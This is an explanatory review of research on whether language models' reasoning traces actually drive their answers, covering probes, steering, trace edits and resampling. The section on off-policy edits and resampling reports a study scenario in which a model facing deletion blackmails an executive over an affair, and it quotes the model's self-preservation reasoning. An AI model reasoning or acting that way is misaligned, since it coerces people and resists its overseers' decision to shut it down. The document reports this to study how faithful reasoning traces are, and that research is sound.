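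The shorter traces lowered accuracy on the hardest problems. When Lorup allowed both models up to 80,000 tokens, the retrained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 problems than the original (95% interval 1 to 49), mostly in competition mathematics. The original model's long traces sometimes reached a correct answer only after 32,000 tokens.

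## Reading the answer inside the model before it is written

Forcing a model to answer interrupts it, which can affect the answer. A probe avoids this by reading the numbers the model computes while it writes. Researchers using probes have found signs of the final answer long before the text states it, and sometimes before the trace begins. It is less clear whether the answer is settled by then.

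### How a probe works

For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts something about the model, such as whether it will answer yes or no. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

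P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here x is the activations, w is the weights, and w·x is the weighted sum. For example, with only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and weights of 2 and −1, the sum would be 2.5 and the probability 0.92.

To train the probe, researchers run the model on hundreds of questions and record its activations at a chosen point, such as the last token before the trace. They label each recording with the answer the model eventually gave, and adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels. They then test the probe on new questions. Its accuracy is the share of new questions for which it predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

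A probe's high accuracy can mean very little when one answer is much more common than the other. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied models that must decide, at each point in a group conversation, whether to speak up or stay silent. Speaking up is right only about 13% of the time. If a model spoke up that often, a probe that always predicted silence would be about 87% accurate without using any information from inside the model. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of .5, and perfect separation gives 1.

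### Information already in the question

Activations recorded before the trace may contain enough information about the question to predict the answer. Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence about a soldier at Iwo Jima talking into an iPhone contains an anachronism. A program given only the words could learn that "iPhone" beside the name of a battle usually means yes. A probe could pick up the same clue from the activations even if the model had not yet connected the two facts.

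The remedy is to train a second classifier on the text alone and measure how much better the probe does. When Mendi and Bent did this with Qwen3-8B, the text classifier did nearly as well as probes that read activations from before the trace. The probes did clearly better only after the model had reasoned. Without this control, the early probes' results would have looked like evidence of a decision made in advance.

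Some probes predict whether the model will be right rather than what it will say. Moreno Cencerrado and Hawthorne (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predicted success on trivia from activations recorded before the model wrote anything, but their probes did less well on questions that needed mathematical reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe applied eight tokens into the trace had an AUC above .80, compared with .59 for a prediction from the trace's length and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Such a probe may be detecting that a question is easy, much as a teacher can often predict which sums a pupil will get right before the pupil has worked any of them out.

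### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of finding a model's answer partway through its trace. At the same points in each trace, they recorded a probe's prediction, forced the model to answer, and asked a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from the text alone which option the model was heading for. The monitor could also reply that the text did not yet show one. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

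On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On the science questions, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. The table gives the average difference between the slopes of the accuracy curves. A value near zero means the answer became readable inside the model and in the text at about the same rate.

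| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | .417 | .505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | .012 | .010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, recall | .435 | .334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | .227 | .185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very strong for DeepSeek-R1 but moderate for gpt-oss-120b. Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative if it continues as though the question were open when the model is already confident of its answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability over 90% from the beginning, but the trace started with a line about needing to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

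Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which were to avoid solving the question and to withhold an answer when unsure. The monitor therefore measured when the text showed a preference for an answer. A reader who knew the subject could have predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer to many of the recall questions without seeing the trace.

The probe might also have computed part of the answer itself. It was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token, and it matched DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over positions in the trace. A linear probe reached 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%. The random-label result does little to rule out this possibility, because a probe trained on random labels has nothing to learn and would fail in any case. The forced answers are better evidence, since the model produced them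 itself. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it was not just solving the questions.

If the answer is available early, the model should be able to stop early. Boppana and colleagues ended the trace once the probe was confident enough, and saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions with similar accuracy. Larger savings reduced accuracy more. DeepSeek-R1 lost 3% of its original score on the science questions when it used half as many tokens. Scalena and colleagues, who used probes to detect the commitment boundary, shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. As in Lorup's early-stopping test, some of the lost accuracy may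 come from answers that later steps would have corrected.

The summary of *Reasoning Theater* also states that inflection points, where a trace backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation, occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The counts support a weaker claim. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Inflection points were about twice as common in the other traces (0.045 per step, compared with 0.020), but the high-confidence traces still had about one every 50 steps. The order of events also differed between models. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's reading, whereas gpt-oss-120b's inflection points tended to precede them. Both patterns depended on how Boppana and colleagues defined a shift.

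### Answers readable before the trace

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in a model's activations before it wrote any reasoning. They gave five small non-reasoning models four kinds of yes-or-no question and recorded activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Their probe was the average activation when the model went on to answer "yes" minus the average when it went on to answer "no". They shuffled which answer was option A so that the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

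They also replaced the traces behind 50 correct answers for each model and task, first with dots and then with a slightly altered trace that implied the opposite answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B, one of the two larger models, are the most informative:

| | Anachronisms | Acceptable behaviour | Plausible sports sentences | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a trace | 87.4% | 89.8% | 77.8% | 65.4% |
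| Accuracy with a trace | 87.8% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| AUC of the probe before the trace | .999 | .996 | .956 | .878 |
| Answer changes when dots replace the trace | 2% | 0% | 52% | 20% |
| Answer changes when a misleading trace replaces it | 70% | 18% | 54% | 38% |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where the trace helped most, as expected if the model worked out those answers while writing. On anachronisms, the trace barely improved accuracy, and the model nearly always gave the same answer without it. Yet a misleading trace changed 70% of those answers. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed in advance "but held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can still overturn them.

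The results on the sports questions are harder to reconcile with the idea that the answer is fixed in advance. The probe predicted the answer very well before the trace, but the model gave a different answer in about half of the cases when dots replaced the trace. The dots may have disrupted the model's answers, since all the worked examples in its prompt contained reasoning. Even so, the probe's success did not guarantee that the model would give the same answer without its trace.

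### What steering adds

A probe shows that some pattern in the activations predicts the answer, but the pattern might have no influence on it. The needle on a thermometer predicts whether a room will feel warm, but pushing the needle does not heat the room. Steering is a way to find out whether a pattern works more like a thermostat. The experimenter adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes:

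new activations = old activations + α × (average for "yes" − average for "no")

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. Cox and colleagues compared these pushes with equally large ones in random directions at right angles to the probe's. Strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as would happen if the model were guessing between two options. Pushes along the probe's direction changed more answers, so that direction has some influence on the answer.

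In some cases, the steered models supported the imposed answer with a false premise. Asked about a sentence in which Lionel Messi shoots a free throw, one model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the reasoning was sound but the conclusion contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a random sample of 200 traces that ended in a wrong answer. It classified 47 as having a false premise that supported the conclusion, 40 as having true premises that did not support it, 108 as having both faults, and five as sound. The models therefore argued coherently for the imposed answer less often than they reasoned incoherently.

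These results do not show that an answer the model formed before the trace caused the text that followed. Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including the final answer, so they may have biased that answer directly, which would explain the limes. In the Messi trace, steering may instead have produced the false premise, which then led to the answer, in which case the answer depended on the trace.

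Steering also failed on gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried. It hardly changed the model's answers, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above .9. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before the first token of the trace, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above .9. The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether it pushed toward or away from calling the tool. Steering along an unrelated direction changed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume,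 then used it as if it were a play command and set the volume to 100.

Early decisions should be easy to find in tool choice. Datta and colleagues found that forced answers almost never changed on this task, and some requests come with no tools at all, which a probe could detect without detecting a decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) points out that an early readout is not a failure when the right decision is obvious. Steering also changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first. On one test, it induced a tool call in 62% of cases with a trace and 29% without. A trace that merely justified a fixed decision should not have made that decision easier to change, although a trace also gives the experimenter more tokens to steer.

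### Decodability and commitment

Dalton (2026) argues in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that being able to decode an answer does not show that the model is committed to it. The model might give a different answer if asked at that moment, or abandon the decoded answer a few steps later. The decoded pattern might also play no part in producing the answer.

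Dalton's evidence comes from addition, where the intermediate results are known. In 47 + 38, the units make 15, so a 1 carries into the tens column and the total is 85. Switching off the model's internal record of that carry should change the total to 75. Dalton trained probes to read carries in versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from different stages of training. At the end of the prompt, the probes identified the carry into a column 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the total. Two other methods of altering the carry also failed. One produced the predicted total in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and the other never did.

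Dalton also forced answers throughout the traces for four-digit and six-digit sums. The models could often give the right total before the trace began, mostly lost that ability during it, and regained it near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of traces had reached a point after which every forced answer was correct.

This evidence against early answers is weaker than it first appears. The probes read carries, and they did worse than guessing when Dalton tried to read the digits of the total, so the experiment contains no case where an answer could be read from the model and the model later gave a different one. The failed steering shows only that these methods could not control the carry. The interruption may have caused the dip in the middle, since forced answers are sometimes only partial results. And because only correct answers counted as settled, a model that kept giving the same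 wrong total was never counted.

Another of Dalton's tests supports the argument better. Two versions of the model got ten sums right when they answered without reasoning, but one version had also written traces that led to wrong totals. Given those traces, the version that wrote them gave the wrong total all ten times, and the other version did so seven times. Ten sums is a small sample, but in these cases a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and its own unedited reasoning led it to a wrong answer.

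Han and colleagues also caution that a probe that seems to detect a model's decision may be detecting the next word. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, whether or not that name is its final answer. They tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, reading Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe for the candidate about to appear was right 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance.

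That cannot explain all the early readings. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, a probe could read the final answer more easily than the next option the model would mention. The probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the trace had referred to any option. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the first test, so the researchers could not tell which difference reversed the result.

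The central finding of *Reasoning Theater* holds despite these objections. On easy multiple-choice questions, large reasoning models often have their final answer available well before the text shows it, and forced answers and early stopping both confirm this without relying on the probe alone. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that models decide first and then write a justification. Steering shows that some early patterns can influence an answer, but the misleading traces show that an answer can still change even when it can be read almost perfectly in advance.

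### A leaning before drafting

A writer's first opinion can predict the final one even if writing sometimes changes the writer's mind. In Trouche and colleagues' second experiment, predicting people's final answers from their quick first ones would have been right 86% of the time and wrong for exactly the people who changed their minds while writing. A probe with 86% accuracy could likewise be wrong in exactly the cases where the reasoning trace changed the model's decision. For Esakkiraja and colleagues' models, the decision that the probe read before the trace matched the one it read at the end in just over 80% of cases.

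DeepSeek-R1 reversed a leaning of this kind when asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the trace went through the options. At step 38 the trace mentioned the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer. The probe had probably been right about the model's earlier leaning, just as Kennedy's first vote accurately recorded his. A researcher could test how firm the leaning was by restarting DeepSeek-R1 many times from just before step 38 and counting how often the trace mentioned the version difference.

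## Changing steps in the trace to see whether the answer follows

A different trace could have led to a different answer even if a probe can predict the answer before the trace begins. Researchers therefore also change a step in the trace, let the model continue, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. The results can be hard to interpret because models often detect the change.

### Four early tests

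In 2023 Lanham and colleagues ran four such tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions after writing traces that averaged four sentences. Each test aimed to rule out one way in which a trace could fail to explain the answer:

- They forced answers partway through the trace and treated an early match with the final answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.
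- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model wrote the rest of the trace from there. An unchanged answer was again a sign of post-hoc reasoning.
- They reworded the start of the trace and let the model continue. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the wording carried information that human readers could not see.
- They replaced the trace with filler, to see whether extra computation alone would help.

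Rewording hardly affected accuracy, and filler did not help, but mistakes often changed the answer. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had to find the share of the population with at least four. In its own trace, it multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When a mistake changed the 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

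Reliance on the trace varied widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues gave each task a score that is 0 if the change never affects the answer and rises as it does so more often:

| Task | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy gained from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
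| Choosing the right ending for a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but rarely made the model more accurate overall. Comparing accuracy with and without a trace is therefore a poor way to measure how much the answers depend on it.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggested that larger models rely less on a trace because they can more often predict the answer without it.

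Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a similar trend in Meta's Llama 2 models but questioned the measure behind it, which is the share of questions a model answers the same way with and without a trace. A weak model can score high simply by favouring one letter. They corrected for this by shuffling the options:

corrected score = (share of answers that are the same with and without a trace) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

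A higher score is supposed to mean a less faithful trace. With four options, a model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1, while a model that always knows the right answer scores 1/0.25 = 4, because shuffling leaves the right answer under the same letter only a quarter of the time. The corrected score therefore rises with ability almost by definition, and in the experiments it tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74). The finding about size may reflect little more than better models needing a trace less often.

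### Ignoring, correcting or carrying forward a change

Reasoning models write much longer traces and often go back over their own steps, so later studies also look at what a model writes after the change. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives an example about a shopper who has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The researchers alter the model's step to "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12", delete everything after it and let the model continue. The model can do three things:

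- It can ignore the change and write that she has 8 apples.
- It can correct the change by pointing out that the problem says 3, not 7.
- It can carry the change forward and write that she has 12 apples.

The main experiment used Google's Gemma-2-9B and 7,691 questions that it had answered correctly in at least three steps. The researchers changed numbers or operations in grade-school maths problems. On the other tasks they used verbal edits, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They then repeated the experiment with two more models. The table shows how often each model carried the change forward, with its accuracy on unaltered questions in brackets:

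| Model | Grade-school maths | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama carried changes forward more often on tasks they found harder, and Llama, the less accurate of the two, did so more often on every task. The type of edit explains little of the difference between tasks. When the researchers used verbal edits on the grade-school problems as well, Gemma carried only 6.5% of them forward. When they changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, the rate was 64.5%, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of edit in the easy problems. Adding 1 to a number had almost the same effect as more than doubling it.

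The exam questions are the cleanest comparison because they all had the same format and the same kinds of edit. Gemma carried forward 7.5% of the changes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a subject called global facts.

The difference between the exam questions and the hard puzzles is less certain. Software labelled a continuation as carrying the change forward mainly because its answer was wrong, and it sometimes misread correct answers to the puzzles. Two people checked a random sample and found that the change carried forward in 0% of continuations for grade-school maths, 15% for the exam questions and 24% for the puzzles. The order is the same as in the software's labels, but the gap between the exam questions and the puzzles is smaller.

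DeepSeek's model does not fit the pattern as well. It was least accurate on the puzzles and carried the most changes forward there, but it carried few forward on grade-school maths despite getting most of those problems wrong. The study attributes its low rates to training that encourages self-checking. However, the altered steps came from the solution the model writes after its reasoning section. If the earlier reasoning was still in its input, the model could have taken the right answer from there.

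Early changes had more effect than late ones. Across all tasks, Gemma carried forward 33.5% of changes made a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those made three-quarters of the way through. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports another experiment, in which corrupting a step had no effect once 70% to 85% of the trace was complete. This agrees with the experiment that changed numbers on either side of the commitment boundary.

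These models are small and old by current standards. If a model's answer depends more on its trace when the task is hard for that model, a stronger model should show the same pattern on harder problems, and changing its trace should rarely change its answer on the tasks in the table. The study did not test models large enough to check this.

### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

When changing a step leaves the answer the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have detected the error in it. An unchanged answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the model uses its trace.

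The wording of a continuation does not always show whether the model rejected an inserted error or never used it. In one puzzle, the researchers inserted the claim that "not(True) evaluates to True", and Gemma calculated with the correct value, False, without commenting on the claim. The study used a language model to classify such cases, but the results depended heavily on its instructions. Among continuations with an unchanged answer, the share labelled as ignoring the change ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions. The version that gave the highest share agreed best with the human annotators, so most of these continuations contained no visible correction, though a model can also correct an error silently.

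Other recoveries are easy to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to the traces of nine reasoning models, such as inserting a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They sampled eight continuations after each change, and in nearly all cases most of the eight recovered the right answer. When a passage about the American Civil War appeared in the middle of a number problem, one model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and returned to the problem, so it had clearly read the passage even though its answer did not change.

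A change can also affect the trace without affecting the answer. The Wikipedia paragraphs made the rest of the trace 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model. Wrong steps made it 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much even after a harmless step from another model, so the interruption alone can make a model write more.

The near-complete recovery is partly due to the choice of problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, including a model with just 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the models could probably have solved many of these problems again from the question, which was still in the input.

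Rewording gave a different result from Lanham and colleagues' test. It lowered accuracy more consistently than the other six changes did, although accuracy usually stayed high. The reworded traces contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models then expressed less doubt themselves, in about 8% of the sentences they wrote next, compared with 15% in ordinary traces. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces. Accuracy may therefore fall because rewording removes phrases such as "let me check" that lead a model to look for mistakes, so a drop need not mean that the original contained a hidden code.

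*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into reasoning traces, then compares both the reasoning that follows and the final answer with the correct solution. If the reasoning repeats the error but the final answer is right, that would suggest the model got the answer some other way.

### Why a changed answer can mislead too

An edit that implies a particular new answer is more informative than a strange sentence, because a strange sentence can disrupt a model even if the model doesn't use its content. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer, such as adding up the marks on a grading sheet. If an edit raises one mark by two points, the total should also rise by two.

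In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested whether a model's answer follows a changed step, using chains of lookups among made-up words. The prompt listed facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model had to follow two to six of them and write down each intermediate word. When the researchers replaced one of those words in the trace, Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the new word 88.2% of the time.

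They then tried activation patching, which keeps the written word but replaces the model's activations at that position with ones recorded when it had written the other word. The model then gave the answer implied by the other word 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% when they patched a random position. They conclude that editing text overstates how much the model's computation depends on its written steps.

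That conclusion is uncertain. Patching one of the original facts in the prompt should have changed the answer if any patch could, but it did so only 83% of the time. Patching also leaves the original word available in the layers below the patch, so it may understate the effect. Both methods show that Qwen3-4B usually relied on its written steps in this task.

### Sentences the model would not have written

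The main criticism of these experiments is that they use sentences the model would be unlikely to write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call such changes off-policy edits. An on-policy edit uses a sentence the model could plausibly have produced at that point.

A sentence that a researcher puts into the trace is rarely one the model would have written there, so the model may treat it as an error and work around it. This is somewhat like the way people reject their own arguments when they think a stranger wrote them.

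Macar and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which a model manages email for a company that is about to wipe the model. The inbox reveals that the executive in charge is having an affair, and in the traces they chose, the model decided to blackmail him. They inserted sentences that might change its course, such as ones expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. Some were written by hand, and others came from other models or from other points in the same model's traces. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning.

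On average, the hand-written and borrowed sentences barely changed the blackmail rate. The resampled ones had far larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The researchers found the same contrast in a second scenario, about whistleblowing.

The text immediately after each insertion suggests how this happened. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the model's plan there in 67% of cases. Off-policy sentences did so almost as often, in 62% to 65% of cases, but the model must usually have returned to its original plan later. A researcher who read only the next few lines would have greatly overestimated the effect of the off-policy sentences.

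The resampled sentences may also have worked better because they were more relevant. After the model speculated that the executive's girlfriend might have his passcode, one resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." A borrowed sentence was "But I'm not sure", which could appear anywhere. Macar and colleagues also let an AI agent choose sentences using the probabilities that the model assigned to them, but these still had less effect than the resampled ones.

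The criticism applies less clearly to mathematics, where hand-written sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines in only 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Changing a number in a sum also has a definite consequence, while adding a general expression of doubt may not. Tests like the one with the apples are therefore probably more reliable than hand-written edits to reasoning about an open-ended decision.

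### Resampling a step

Resampling can also measure the influence of a sentence that the model has already written, without adding any outside text. The procedure comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*:

1. Keep the trace up to the sentence in question, but leave that sentence out.
2. Let the model continue from there 100 times and record the final answers.
3. Put the sentence back, let the model continue another 100 times and record those answers.
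4. From the runs in step 2, keep only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that has a different meaning.
5. Compare the two sets of answers.

For the comparison they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

importance = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

The sum is over all possible answers a, where p(a) is an answer's share of the runs without the sentence and q(a) is its share of the runs with it. If a sentence moves the model from an even split between two answers to 90% for one of them, its importance is 0.51. A move from 50% to 53% gives an importance of about 0.002.

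A replaced idea can come back later. If the sentence "I could threaten to reveal the affair" is removed, the model may write something similar ten lines later, and the original would then seem unimportant because the later sentence had the same effect. Macar and colleagues therefore search each new continuation for the idea. If it reappears, they resample from that point and repeat until it is gone. The number of rounds an idea survives is its resilience. They then recalculate the original sentence's importance using only runs in which the idea never returned.

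In the blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important under the basic procedure. Once the researchers removed ideas completely, sentences that formed a plan stood out. A reader would probably see the motive in statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but these disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003.

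Removing a sentence about survival leaves the threat of being wiped in the prompt. The result shows that the model could reach its decision without those sentences, but the threat itself might still have influenced that decision. Macar and colleagues also caution that their method does not examine the model's internal computation.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from each sentence, with half the trace left to write on average, takes roughly 30 million tokens per trace. Removing recurring ideas takes more. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model in real time, though they expect that carefully choosing which positions to resample from would reduce the compute needed.

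### The few sentences that matter most

Bogdan and colleagues applied the procedure to 20 traces from a distilled reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that its answers could move in either direction. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to be the most influential. Sentences that only did calculations had less influence, because an earlier plan had often made them almost inevitable.

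One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model began with a shortcut, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three. As the model pursued the shortcut, its chance of eventually getting the right answer fell. In the thirteenth sentence it wrote that it would convert the number to decimal first, and its chance rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model can't yet give the result of a calculation it has only planned.

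Influential steps were also rare in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), which ran 50 continuations from each step and measured how much the step raised or lowered the chance of the original final answer. For Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, about 2% of steps on mathematics problems changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points, and the share was lower with the mode on. Nearly all responses to the hardest problems contained at least one such step, while many responses to easier ones contained none. This supports the link between a problem's difficulty and the answer's dependence on the trace, without using inserted errors.

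The wording of a step often gives little sign of whether it matters. In one geometry trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues object that the divergence measure does not show whether a step helped or hurt, and that it rises even when probability only moves between irrelevant answers. Their ranking of steps also differed somewhat. With reasoning mode on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most likely to matter in correct responses. The evidence that a few steps have most of the influence is therefore stronger than the evidence that those steps are usually plans.

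Resampling can also miss a step that the answer needs. When multiplying 3,417 by 2,068, a model might write the same partial products every time, so resampling one of them would have no measured effect, but changing a digit in it might change the total. Neither method can replace the other, because resampling tests whether the answer depended on the model writing this step instead of something else it could have written, while editing tests whether the later text uses what the step contains.

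| Change to the trace | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | The model used the error, or the edit disrupted it. | The model did not use the step, or it caught the error. |
| Make an edit that implies a specific new answer | If the model gives that answer, it very probably used the edited content. | The model did not use the content, or it restored the original. |
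| Reword without changing the meaning | The wording mattered, perhaps by prompting checks. | The exact wording was probably not needed. |
| Resample one step | Writing this step and not a likely alternative affected the answer. | The alternatives led to the same answer, or the idea came back later. |
| Resample until the idea is gone | The idea affected the answer. | The model could reach the answer without writing the idea down. |

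## Whether second thoughts in a trace revise the answer

In a trace, phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" can introduce a check that leaves the answer unchanged, even though they read like a writer changing their mind. Several studies have counted how often such passages alter the answer. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the studies count different kinds of change in different parts of the trace.

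### Kinds of revision

Researchers who study human writers faced the same ambiguity. In 1980 Nancy Sommers compared how students and experienced adults revised their essays. The students mostly swapped words and phrases, while the experienced writers reworked the argument. A year later Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte separated surface changes from changes of meaning. A surface change, such as a corrected spelling or a paraphrase, doesn't alter the information in the text. A change of meaning adds information or removes information that readers could not infer from the rest. The largest changes of meaning would also alter a summary of the text.

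Writers can also fix problems they haven't noticed. In *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, Becker describes a 1986 experiment in which Linda Flower and colleagues planted problems in a coach's letter about college sports and asked people to turn it into a handout for new students. Expert writers detected only 58% of the problems but removed 91%, because they often rewrote a passage without diagnosing everything wrong with it. Prompting people to look for faults does not guarantee better text. When Bereiter and Scardamalia gave schoolchildren cards that led them through evaluating and revising each sentence, 74% of the children found writing easier, but their revisions usually did not improve the text.

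A similar classification works for traces. The examples again use the problem of counting the numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5.

| Second thought | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change of wording | "In other words, 60 of the numbers qualify." | None on the answer or the working |
| Confirming recheck | "Wait, let me check. Every ten numbers include six of these, so 60." | The answer has survived a test |
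| Change of method | "Wait, it's easier to count the numbers that neither 2 nor 5 divides." | A new route, which may lead to the same answer |
| Change of answer | "Wait, 70 counts the multiples of 10 twice, so it's 60." | A new answer |

A model can switch methods and keep its answer, or correct a mistake without switching methods. The number of method switches is therefore a poor guide to the number of corrections, and vice versa.

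### Changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest search for changes of approach, collecting over a million traces for *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. Most came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model they trained by reinforcement learning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle about freeing a trapped car. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens).

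A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included a cue such as "wait" or "this fails because" and GPT-4o judged that the model then materially revised its plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On a sample of 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time, so people also find shifts hard to identify.

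d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also defined a stricter "aha" event, which belongs to a problem at one stage of training and not to a single trace. At every earlier stage, the model had to have failed the problem almost always and shown almost no shifts. At the current stage, traces with a shift had to be right more often than traces in general:

P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ

Here δ is a minimum gain set by the researchers. Their detector flagged these events in only 1.79% of samples, partly because of how they are defined. Under the default thresholds, one correct trace out of eight at any earlier stage rules a problem out, no matter how useful a later shift is.

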